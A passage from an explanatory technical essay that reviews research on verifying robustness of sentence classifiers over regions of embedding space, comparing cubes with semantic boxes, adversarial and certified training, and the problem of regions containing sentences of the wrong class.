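They compared cubes of two sizes with a single large box. They drew the box around all the positive sentences, then shrank it to exclude the negative ones. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier based on DeepPoly-style linear bounds.

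| Regions | Robot: verified | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: verified | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One large box | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

Nearly all the small cubes can be verified, but they contain almost no sentences other than the ones at their centres. On the medical data, they contain 10 of the 11,209 rewordings. The share is higher for the robot questions, probably because of the near-duplicates in that dataset. A small edit to one question can produce another question in the dataset, which has its own cube.

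The large box was unlikely to be verified because the network gets about 6% of the robot training sentences wrong, and any misclassified positive sentence inside the box is a counterexample. Dividing the box into clusters helped very little. With 50 to 250 boxes, ERAN verified at most 1.33% of them on robot questions and at most 4.08% on medical queries.

Casadio and colleagues mistakenly write that the cubes with $\epsilon = 0.05$ reach "up to 48%" generalisability with up to 5% verifiability, but the highest generalisability in their table is 38.47%. The 48% may come from the word-level boxes discussed below, which hold 47.67%. The 2025 journal version of the paper repeats the 48%. The two maxima also belong to different datasets, and the cubes that hold 38.47% of the robot rewordings have zero verifiability with ERAN.

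### Volume in 30 dimensions

The volume of a box is the product of its sides, so in 30 dimensions small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. A cube with $\epsilon = 0.05$ has sides of 0.1 and a volume of $0.1^{30} = 10^{-30}$. The large box for robot questions has a volume of $7.55 \times 10^{-11}$, which corresponds to an average side of

$$(7.55 \times 10^{-11})^{1/30} \approx 0.46$$

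"Average side" here means the side of a cube with the same volume. For robot questions, the regions compare as follows:

| Region | Average side | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 0.01 | $10^{-60}$ |
| Cube, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.10 | $10^{-30}$ |
| One of 250 clusters, on average | 0.20 | $6.4 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| Large box | 0.46 | $7.55 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Box around all training sentences | 0.72 | $6.14 \times 10^{-5}$ |

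The large box has almost $10^{20}$ times the volume of the cubes with $\epsilon = 0.05$, but it is less than five times as wide. This makes it less surprising that generalisability rises only from 38% to 51%.

A sentence is inside a box only if all 30 of its coordinates are within the limits. If each coordinate had an independent 2% chance of being outside, 45% of sentences would fall outside the box. Real coordinates are not independent, but this example shows how a box that covers most values of each coordinate can still miss nearly half of the rewordings.

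Casadio and colleagues find it encouraging that their best regions contain up to 47.67% of the rewordings while covering a tiny part of the space. The regions fill about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ of the box around all the training sentences. (Their table mislabels this fraction as a percentage.) However, even a single cube a seventh as wide as the box fills only about $10^{-26}$ of it. The rewordings are also not scattered evenly through the space. Each is a small edit of a sentence at the centre of a region, so one would expect many to land near that sentence.

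### The same problem with images

The images near a training image are mostly slightly noisy copies of it, not new pictures of the same kind of object. Image verification therefore has a problem similar to the embedding gap, which is usually presented as specific to text because every point near an image is at least another image.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that the verifiable cubes around training images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, contained none of the test images. This is because the largest $\epsilon$ for these images in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and even the two most similar images of each digit were much further apart than that. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) makes the same objection to using neighbourhoods of known examples as specifications.

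Geng and colleagues propose regions defined by the network's internal activity instead of distance. To build the region for the digit 1, they run the network on all training images of a 1 and record which ReLU units are active on at least 99% of them and which are inactive on at least 99%. The region consists of every image that produces this pattern. Marabou proved that the network classifies all such images as a 1. The region contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%).

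Relaxing the pattern brings back the trade-off. If the pattern includes only the units that behave the same way on all training images of a 1, the region contains 99% of the test images. But Marabou could then rule out only two of the nine possible wrong answers, even after Geng and colleagues restricted the region to images within 0.2 of a single example.

So verified regions can contain a large share of new inputs, at least for simple images. The drawback is that the pattern describes how one network responds to the digit 1, so a retrained network would need a new pattern. A box around rewordings depends only on the embedded sentences, so researchers can use the same box to compare different classifiers.

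### Whether semantic boxes are easier to verify

Casadio and colleagues built semantic boxes from several kinds of rewording and compared them with the cubes of $\epsilon = 0.05$. They ran both ERAN and Marabou, which is complete. The table shows a selection, with average volumes relative to the cube:

| Dataset | Regions | Relative volume | ERAN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Cubes | 1 | 0.00% | 1.79% |
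| Robot | All typos | 1.5 | 0.87% | 4.88% |
| Robot | Inserted characters | 0.3 | 2.63% | 9.72% |
| Robot | Word-level edits | 1.3 | 1.80% | 11.69% |
| Medical | Cubes | 1 | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Medical | All typos | 0.8 | 39.71% | 64.03% |
| Medical | Repeated characters | 0.01 | 48.71% | 66.83% |
| Medical | Polyjuice | 200 | 50.09% | 61.57% |

Both tools verified every kind of semantic box more often than the cubes on both datasets, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the tool. On medical queries, the Polyjuice boxes led by 45 percentage points with ERAN and by 24 with Marabou. ERAN's bounds were too loose to verify many cubes on which the network was in fact robust, and this accounts for about half of the 45-point gap.

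The ranking of the semantic boxes also changed. Polyjuice boxes were the easiest medical regions to verify with ERAN but the hardest semantic ones with Marabou. Marabou's figures may still be too low because of timeouts. On the robustly trained medical network, it verified 82% of the Polyjuice boxes, while α,β-CROWN verified 88%.

Casadio and colleagues attribute the lead partly to shape, which they call precision. Suppose a box has sides of 0.2 in 15 coordinates and 0.05 in the other 15. Its volume is $(0.2 \times 0.05)^{15} = 10^{-30}$, the same as the cube's. If rewording a sentence mostly changes the first 15 coordinates, the box will contain more rewordings than the cube. If the network's scores change fastest in the other 15, the box will also be easier to verify.

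This explanation is plausible, but average volumes are a weak test of it, and median volumes would be more informative. The 989 Polyjuice boxes have an average volume about 200 times that of the cube. A single box with sides 50% longer than the cube's could produce that average, even if the other 988 had almost no volume. Most semantic boxes could therefore be much smaller than the cubes, which would make them easier to verify whatever their shape.

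Casadio and colleagues did not compare their semantic boxes with boxes that have the same widths around every sentence. Those widths could be set by measuring how much rewordings typically change each coordinate. If the standard boxes verified as often as the semantic ones, the advantage would come from choosing sensible widths, and there would be no need to reword every sentence separately.

### Whether semantic boxes hold more rewordings

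The evidence is weaker for generalisability. Casadio and colleagues report it for only one kind of semantic box per dataset:

| Dataset | Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Semantic boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 38.47% | 47.67% (word-level edits) |
| Medical | 28.49% | 28.74% (Polyjuice) |

On medical queries, the semantic boxes contain 3,222 of the 11,209 rewordings and the cubes contain 3,194. The difference is negligible even though the Polyjuice boxes have a much larger average volume.

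The lead of 9.2 points on robot questions is larger, but the test favours the semantic boxes. Six of the eleven types of edit in the robot test are the same word-level edits that Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes, although they describe the test rewordings as unseen. Some of these edits have only one likely result. For example, "Are you a robot?" has one verb, so putting it into the past tense should always give "Were you a robot?" If that sentence helped to set the limits of the box, the box must contain it.

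The overlap could be large enough to matter. Each box was built from six edited sentences, and each original has about 50 test rewordings. If all six reappear in the test, they make up 12% of it, which is more than the boxes' entire lead over the cubes. The cubes would also contain some of the six, so the overlap may not explain the whole lead. A fair test would remove the duplicates, or build the boxes from word-level edits and test them only on typos.

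Even without duplicates, all the test rewordings come from the sentences that the regions surround. The results therefore show how well the regions cover small edits of known questions, but not whether a region would contain a question that someone phrased independently. This matters particularly for medical queries, since a question about a complaint missing from the dataset may be far from every region.

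A better test for robot questions would be to embed the 143 positive utterances that Gros and colleagues collected from crowd workers and count how many fall inside the boxes. Given the grammar's 48%, the share could be well below the figures for automatic edits, although a box can contain sentences that no rule produces.

### Rewordings in regions that verify

All of these generalisability figures count every region, including those the verifier could not prove. For a guarantee, what matters is the share of rewordings that fall inside verified regions. A rough estimate is the product of the two measures, which assumes that verified regions hold their proportional share of the rewordings. With Marabou's results for the larger regions and ERAN's for the small cubes, this gives:

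| Regions | Robot | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.7% | 10.8% |
| Semantic boxes | 5.6% | 17.7% |

The true shares are probably lower, because smaller regions are easier to verify and tend to contain fewer sentences. In a later experiment with a wider mix of rewordings, Casadio and colleagues counted only verified regions and got shares of 2.85% for robot questions and 58.82% for medical queries with ordinarily trained networks. These are almost the same as the shares of boxes verified, which would be expected if the test used the same rewordings as those used to build the boxes.

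On rough estimates, semantic boxes do better on both datasets, mostly because they are easier to verify. They remain easier to verify with a complete verifier, although the reason is still unclear. The claim that they also contain more new sentences has no real support on medical queries and only uncertain support on robot questions.

The comparison would also be fairer with more than two sizes of cube, because the two that Casadio and colleagues tested differ tenfold in width and the best balance may lie between them. On medical queries, as the cubes grow from the smaller size to the larger, verifiability falls from 98% to 38% and generalisability rises from almost nothing to 28%. If cubes with $\epsilon = 0.03$ verified 80% of the time and contained 23% of the rewordings, the product of the two rates would be 18.4%, slightly better than the semantic boxes. Two sizes are too few to show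 whether such a cube exists, so a well-chosen $\epsilon$ might do as well as rewording every sentence.

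## Training networks so that more regions can be verified

The share of regions that a verifier can prove robust depends on the network as well as the regions. The ordinary medical classifier that Casadio and colleagues trained gets 94% of test sentences right, but Marabou could prove it robust on only 38% of the cubes with $\epsilon = 0.05$. Accuracy and the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, both depend on the network's outputs at individual sentences. With two classes, the usual loss at an input with margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. It is close to zero when the margin is large, and it does not depend on the network's outputs at nearby inputs.

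A low rate can come from a fragile network or from loose bounds, and training can address both. In the two-input network used earlier to illustrate verifiers, the margin at the centre of the square is 1, but a training method could use either of two other margins:

| Margin used in training | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 1 | 0.31 |
| Smallest in the square | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Interval lower bound | −0.2 | 0.80 |

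Ordinary training reduces the loss at the centre of the square. Adversarial training searches for the worst point in the square and reduces the loss there. Certified training reduces the loss computed from the verifier's bound.

### Adding reworded sentences to the data

Data augmentation is the simplest remedy. Casadio and colleagues added altered versions of each positive sentence to the training data and trained as usual. They trained separate networks for typos, word-level edits and Polyjuice rewordings.

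On medical queries, this reduced the number of regions Marabou verified for all eight kinds tested. Adding typos to the training data lowered the verification rate on boxes built from typos from 64% to 37%, and adding Polyjuice rewordings lowered the rate on Polyjuice boxes from 62% to 38%. The rates fell even though every added sentence belonged to the positive class, which the network must predict throughout a region for it to be verified.

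Overfitting may be the reason, since typo augmentation raised accuracy on the medical training data from 96.3% to 99.1% but lowered test accuracy from 94.5% to 93.5%. A decision boundary that bends around more individual points can leave more counterexamples between those points.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that augmentation decreases verifiability, but their results for robot questions are mixed. For these questions, typo augmentation raised Marabou's verification rate on all seven kinds of semantic box. On the boxes built from typos, Marabou's rate rose from 4.9% to 8.5%, while ERAN's fell from 0.9% to zero. The network probably became more robust but harder to bound.

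### Adversarial training on boxes

Adversarial training looks for a bad point in each region and trains the network on it. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name, it climbs the loss:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\big[x^{(t)} + \gamma \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)}, c)\big)\big]$$

The gradient shows which way to move each coordinate to increase the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the correct class $c$. The step uses only the gradient's sign, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. If the step leaves the region $S$, the projection brings the point back. If $S$ is a box, the projection replaces any coordinate outside its limits with the nearest limit.

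In the two-input example, the search starts at $(0.4, 0)$. The loss there rises as $x_2$ falls and does not depend on $x_1$, so four steps of 0.1 reach $(0.4, -0.4)$, where the margin is 0.2, its true minimum. In a larger network the search can stop short of the worst point, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the point the search found, and the search runs again with the new weights.

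The step size $\gamma$ is a single number on an epsilon-cube. Casadio and colleagues make it a vector, with $\odot$ multiplying coordinate by coordinate, because the sides of a semantic box can differ greatly in length. If one side is 0.2 long and another 0.02, a step of 0.05 is reasonable for the first but longer than the second side. A vector could set each step to a tenth of its side, giving 0.02 and 0.002.

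For medical queries, Marabou's verification rates were:

| Training | Test accuracy | Cubes | All typos | Repeated characters | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.49% | 37.96% | 64.03% | 66.83% | 61.57% |
| Typo augmentation | 93.46% | 1.14% | 37.05% | 42.47% | 49.65% |
| Polyjuice augmentation | 93.19% | 5.77% | 39.00% | 44.22% | 38.22% |
| PGD on cubes | 95.04% | 62.57% | 79.32% | 80.21% | 66.22% |
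| PGD on typo boxes | 95.09% | 51.70% | 77.59% | 77.98% | 76.58% |
| PGD on Polyjuice boxes | 93.49% | 57.45% | 81.94% | 83.48% | 82.24% |

For robot questions they were:

| Training | Test accuracy | Cubes | All typos | Repeated characters | Word-level edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.57% | 1.79% | 4.88% | 9.46% | 11.69% |
| Typo augmentation | 93.20% | 0.72% | 8.49% | 15.50% | 13.90% |
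| Word-level augmentation | 94.59% | 0.24% | 3.87% | 8.84% | 11.30% |
| PGD on cubes | 92.24% | 18.46% | 21.99% | 32.83% | 41.93% |
| PGD on typo boxes | 92.51% | 7.37% | 30.41% | 45.87% | 41.93% |
| PGD on word-level boxes | 92.37% | 12.17% | 25.82% | 37.45% | 45.12% |

Adversarial training raised every rate in both tables, and test accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points. The boxes stay the same, so they contain as many rewordings as before. Multiplying verifiability by generalisability, as in the earlier rough estimate, gives a rise from 5.6% to about 21.5% in the share of robot rewordings inside verified word-level boxes.

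The method did not help with very large regions. ERAN still verified at most 6% of them after networks were trained on the single large box or on 50 to 250 clusters.

Two features of the experiment probably make the gains look larger than they would be in practice. Casadio and colleagues verified boxes around the same sentences they used for training, so the verification rates resemble accuracy on training data. Studies of image classifiers measure certified accuracy on images held out of training. The boxes also surround only positive sentences, so moving the decision boundary towards the negative ones can raise the rates. The stable accuracy limits how far the boundary can have moved, but Casadio and colleagues do not report accuracy for each class.

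### Whether semantic knowledge makes the difference

Casadio and colleagues attribute the success of robust training to the knowledge built into semantic boxes. Training on plain cubes is a natural control because it uses no rewordings. The network trained on cubes still beat the one trained on typo boxes on all six kinds of medical typo box. Polyjuice training did better than cube training, but only by 2 to 4 points.

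The strongest medical evidence for the semantic explanation comes from the Polyjuice boxes, where Polyjuice training led cube training by 16 points. But with ERAN, cube training led on these boxes, 59.8% to 57.4%, and it had the highest rate on every other kind of medical region too.

The results on the robot questions give better support. Training on typo boxes instead of cubes raised Marabou's verification rate on repeated-character boxes from 33% to 46%. For word-level boxes, training on those boxes instead of cubes raised the rate by only 3 percentage points. Casadio and colleagues trained each network five times but don't report how much verifiability varied between runs, so it is hard to know whether a 3-point gap would recur.

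Region size may explain some of the remaining advantage. In 30 dimensions, a cube with $\epsilon = 0.06$ has more volume than the average Polyjuice box, but Casadio and colleagues did not train on cubes of that size. Their results show that searching for bad points in moderately sized regions helps a great deal. Rewordings seem to help further on some regions, but they are not the main cause of the improvement.

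### Training on interval bounds

Certified training puts a verifier's bound into the loss. Let $\underline{m}_j$ be the interval lower bound on how far the correct class $c$ leads class $j$ anywhere in the region. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

Because the bounds are sound, this loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss. Reducing it makes the network more robust, the interval bounds tighter, or both.

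Halving the weights on both ReLU units in the two-input example gives the margin $0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q) + 1$. The interval bound rises from −0.2 to 0.4, so intervals alone now prove the property. But the network now predicts the second class only where $\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$ exceeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ by more than 2, instead of 1. Any input of the second class with a difference between 1 and 2 is now misclassified, which is a small example of the accuracy lost in certified training.

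The interval loss is hard to reduce from a standing start. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain, the original method gradually enlarges $\epsilon$ and shifts weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss:

$$\kappa\,\mathcal{L} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}, \qquad \kappa \text{ falling from 1 to 0}$$

Newer methods combine interval bounds with adversarial search. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss, $(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$. SABR computes interval bounds over a smaller box around a high-loss point found by PGD. Both methods' losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so they are not sound bounds. This doesn't affect the guarantee, which comes from running a sound verifier on the trained network.

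Casadio and colleagues did not try certified training. Jia and colleagues used it for word substitutions, as did Huang and colleagues, but most of the evidence on it comes from images.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

One would expect tighter bounds to give better training. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite when they trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations at $\epsilon = 0.3$. They measured tightness by how much each relaxation could certify on an ordinarily trained network:

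| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses interval limits only for unstable ReLUs, and CROWN-IBP uses intervals for every layer except the last. Intervals are the loosest method here and gave the best result.

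If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, it can verify everything the looser one can, on any network. Jovanović and colleagues use this to prove that the best possible network for the tighter relaxation must be at least as good as the best one for the looser relaxation. Good networks therefore exist for the tighter methods, but training fails to find them.

The first reason they give is discontinuity. CROWN's fixed rule gives the lower line of an unstable ReLU a slope of either 0 or 1. For a range from −0.99 to 1.01, the slope is 1 and the line's value at the left end is −0.99. If a small change in the weights moves the range to −1.01 to 0.99, the slope becomes 0 and that value jumps to 0. Gradients don't reflect such jumps, so a training step can make the bound much worse. The second reason is sensitivity. With some relaxations, the loss is a complicated function of the weights,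 and a gradient is accurate only over very short steps. Interval bounds avoid both problems.

Attempts to repair one property of a relaxation often damaged another. How the network adapts to the bounds during training also matters. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are unusually tight, while training with other relaxations does not. How loose the bounds are on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how loose they will be after training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, cites recent attempts to overcome the optimisation problems, so loose bounds may not keep their advantage.

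### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The latest methods add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, both use an adversarially trained teacher. CC-Dist matches the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT matches its output probabilities. Melis and colleagues compare ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs:

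| Method | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | TinyImageNet, $\epsilon = 1/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

The first figure in each pair is ordinary accuracy. Combined methods are clearly better at the small radii. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, certified accuracy has barely changed since plain interval training. SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at that radius but does much worse than the combined methods on the other two problems.

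Small differences between methods in this table mean little, because tuning matters at least as much. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over training settings, with 300 trials per method and problem. They compared each method's Pareto front, the results where neither ordinary nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. The search raised both accuracies by more than 1 point for SABR on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, and by about 2 points for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT leads the less thoroughly tuned MTL-IBP in certified accuracy by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 at that radius and 0.5 points on TinyImageNet.

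Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune on the test set. When the team tuned on separate validation images instead, every front was worse, so published figures are probably too high.

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) conclude instead, in *Veriphi*, that interval training works for digits but fails on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training is better. Their evidence is weak. They trained the adversarial CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon = 8/255$ and the interval one at $2/255$. They also verified their interval-trained digit classifier on 18% of inputs at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 78% at $\epsilon = 0.08$, but the rate should fall as the cubes grow, and samples of 512 images are too large for chance to explain the rise.

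### Robustness and fit to the verifier

De Palma's comparison of teachers and students shows both the accuracy cost and how much training can suit a network to a verifier. For CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy measured on the first 500 test images:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
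| Student, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Teacher, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Student, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The students lose 7 and 23 points of ordinary accuracy. Casadio and colleagues saw almost no such loss, perhaps because they used only adversarial training and worked on an easier two-class problem.

At the smaller radius, the student's certified accuracy is 63 points higher than the teacher's, although it does slightly worse under attack. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%, while the student's is between about 64% and 71%, so the teacher may well be more robust. The student clearly has a structure that the verifier can handle, which is valuable to anyone who needs a proof but does not show that the student is more robust.

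The best training settings also depend on the verifier. As De Palma increased the weight on distillation at the smaller radius, certified accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked at a lower weight with CROWN and interval bounds than with branch and bound, so choosing the weight with one verifier would produce a different network from choosing it with the other.

Training a network on regions of the same shape as those being verified has a similar effect. Marabou verifies 82% of Polyjuice boxes for the medical classifier trained on those boxes, compared with 66% for the one trained on cubes. When the regions being verified are cubes, the classifier trained on cubes does better, with 63% verified compared with 57%.

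## When a verified region contains sentences with the wrong meaning

Robust training can make a network give the same answer throughout a region, but that answer may be wrong for some sentences inside it. Casadio and colleagues give an example from the robot questions. The sentence "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" calls for disclosure. When they asked Vicuna to rephrase it, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This drops the question about being human, so it belongs in the negative class.

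If a box around the first sentence also contains the vector of the rephrasing, a valid proof for the box guarantees that the system misclassifies the rephrasing. The mistake is in the specification, which the verifier takes as given.

A more accurate network does worse on a specification like this. If the network classified the rephrasing correctly, the rephrasing's vector would be a counterexample, and the box would lower the network's verifiability. Adversarial training on the box could then find that vector, or a point near it, and teach the network to misclassify it.

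A filter that looks for robot questions will raise a false alarm if it receives a sentence from the verified region that isn't one. If the verified regions were meant to contain only safe messages, the filter could let through a dangerous message that it was proven to classify as safe.

### Two senses of the embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use "embedding gap" in two senses. The mathematical sense refers to the vectors that match no sentence, and the linguistic sense refers to any distortion that $E$ introduces, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together.

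*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives a small example of the mathematical gap, in which an input can only be "Yes" or "No", encoded as 0 and 1. A verifier that takes the interval from 0 to 1 as its region checks infinitely many values, but only 0 and 1 have a meaning. The network could fail at 0.5, an input that never occurs.

Meaningless vectors therefore make a property harder to prove than it needs to be, but they don't undermine a successful proof, whereas sentences of another class inside the region do. We could list the valid inputs when they were just "Yes" and "No", but the only way to learn which sentences a region contains is to embed candidates one at a time and check whether each falls inside it.

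A semantic box can contain a sentence of the wrong class because the embedding places an unrelated sentence among the rewordings, or because the rewording step produces a sentence of another class, which then helps set the box's limits. Casadio and colleagues observe that studies of text verification mostly ignore both possibilities. They consider a wrong specification more likely here than in many other areas of verification because the specification depends on imperfect tools for generating and embedding sentences.

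### Whether rewordings keep their meaning

To see how often rewording changes the class, Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences. The pairs comprised 100 typos, 90 word-level edits and 100 Vicuna rephrasings. For each pair, the annotators rated similarity of meaning and grammar, and decided whether the positive label was still right. Their answers on the label were:

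| Rewordings | Annotator 1: right / wrong / unsure | Annotator 2: right / wrong / unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, typos and word edits (110) | 88% / 1% / 11% | 85% / 5% / 10% |
| Robot, Vicuna (50) | 78% / 20% / 2% | 70% / 24% / 6% |
| Medical, typos and word edits (80) | 90% / 0% / 10% | 97.5% / 0% / 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna (50) | 88% / 4% / 8% | 74% / 0% / 26% |

Vicuna's robot rephrasings are the clear problem, because a fifth to a quarter of them were judged to have the wrong label. Its medical rephrasings can be very strange without changing the subject. It turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" and rephrased "Where did my period go??" as a sentence about having misplaced a period. It also added low blood sugar to a question about headaches. This addition would matter more if the classifier had to judge how urgent a medical question is.

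The annotators' agreement on the label, measured by intraclass correlation, was only 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.39), where 1 means perfect agreement. This figure is hard to interpret because Casadio and colleagues coded "right" as 1, "wrong" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, which puts "right" further from "unsure" than from "wrong". Each annotator called the label right for about 85% of the pairs, so they agreed on that answer for at least 71% of them.

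Still, they agreed much more on how many rewordings keep their label than on which ones do. This disagreement is a problem for the specification as well as the survey, because if two careful readers disagree about whether a sentence calls for disclosure, a verifier has no settled answer to check.

Sentences with similar meanings can also belong to different classes. One original sentence supposes that a computer can have emotions and asks whether that makes "you" a computer or a human. Its rewording ends with "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two sentences as very similar but said that the label had changed, because "you" had become "it".

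### Filtering by similarity and word overlap

Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rewordings automatically. Their filter uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\|v_1\|\,\|v_2\|}$$

The filter drops any rewording whose similarity to the original sentence is 0.6 or less. With Sentence-BERT, it kept 67% of Vicuna's rephrasings of positive robot questions, 88% of the typos and 99% of the word-level edits. With a much larger GPT-based embedding, it kept 82% of the same rephrasings.

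The filter relies on the embedding, which is one of the two things in doubt. It keeps a faulty rewording if $E$ places it close to the original, and rejects a harmless typo if $E$ places it far away. Most of the 12% of typos that Sentence-BERT rejected were probably harmless, since a mistyped letter rarely changes what a person is asking.

One result looks like an error. For negative robot sentences, the filter kept only about 12.5% of the word-level edits with each of the three embeddings tested, compared with 99% for negative medical sentences. Deleting or repeating a word shouldn't have such different effects in the two datasets. More likely, the software compared many of the edits with the wrong original sentences.

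Filtering raised the share of robot boxes that Marabou could verify from 16% to 22% for robustly trained networks. But removing the points furthest from the original makes a box smaller and so easier to verify, so we would expect this increase even if the filter were useless at detecting changes of meaning. A direct test would be to run the filter on the 290 annotated pairs and see whether it removes the ones that people rejected.

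Casadio and colleagues also measured word overlap with ROUGE-N, a standard score that counts the sequences of $N$ words two sentences share, as a fraction of the sequences in one or the other. Overlap is a poor guide to meaning here. "Are you a robot?" shares three of its four words with "Are you a chump?" and only the word "a" with "Am I speaking with a person?", which is closer in meaning. They accept that a good rephrasing can have a low score.

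They nonetheless suggest, from the change in scores after filtering, that the filter removes rephrasings that copy long stretches of the original and add invented content. The published scores can't support this. For medical queries, the average share of three-word sequences in a rephrasing that also appear in the original falls from 0.471 to 0.131 after filtering. The filter removed only 8% of these rephrasings, so the removed ones would need to average about 4.4 to account for the drop. A share can't exceed 1, so at least one of the two columns must be wrong.

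### Embedding error

To measure the problem in the regions themselves, Casadio and colleagues define embedding error. Let $S_1, \dots, S_l$ be regions meant for one class, and let $V$ be the embeddings of a set of sentences known to belong to another class. Embedding error is the percentage of the regions that contain at least one of them:

$$\text{embedding error} = \frac{100\%}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbb{I}[V \cap S_i \neq \emptyset]$$

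The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A region with fifty wrong-class sentences counts the same as a region with one, so Casadio and colleagues also report the share of wrong-class sentences that fall inside any region, which they call false positives.

For the experiment, they built boxes from up to 16 rewordings of each positive sentence and verified them with Marabou. They used Sentence-BERT, with 22 million parameters, and two GPT-based embeddings with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. The wrong-class sentences were rewordings of the negative training sentences. For robot questions, the results were:

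| Embedding and training | Verifiability | Positive rewordings inside (of 44,013) | Embedding error (of 3,400) | False positives (of 40,270) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, ordinary | 2.56% | 1,256 (2.85%) | 1 (0.03%) | 27 (0.07%) |
| Sentence-BERT, robust | 15.92% | 8,361 (19.00%) | 1 (0.03%) | 72 (0.18%) |
| Sentence-BERT, robust and filtered | 21.89% | 9,530 (21.65%) | 3 (0.09%) | 101 (0.25%) |
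| GPT 1.3B, ordinary | 0.34% | 128 (0.29%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT 1.3B, robust | 11.27% | 5,633 (12.80%) | 2 (0.06%) | 27 (0.07%) |
| GPT 2.7B, ordinary | 0.35% | 183 (0.42%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT 2.7B, robust | 11.63% | 5,950 (13.52%) | 1 (0.03%) | 18 (0.04%) |

For medical queries they were:

| Embedding and training | Verifiability | Positive rewordings inside (of 15,530) | Embedding error (of 989) | False positives (of 12,709) |
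|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, ordinary | 58.71% | 9,135 (58.82%) | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence-BERT, robust | 70.61% | 10,879 (70.05%) | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence-BERT, robust and filtered | 73.47% | 10,964 (70.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT 1.3B, ordinary | 11.02% | 2,092 (13.47%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT 1.3B, robust | 20.19% | 3,133 (20.17%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT 2.7B, ordinary | 13.44% | 2,489 (16.03%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT 2.7B, robust | 24.92% | 3,957 (25.48%) | 0 | 0 |

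Embedding error is above zero in five of the fourteen rows, though Casadio and colleagues write "five out of the twelve". They conclude that the problem exists but is not severe, because it affects at most 0.09% of regions and one could remove those regions.

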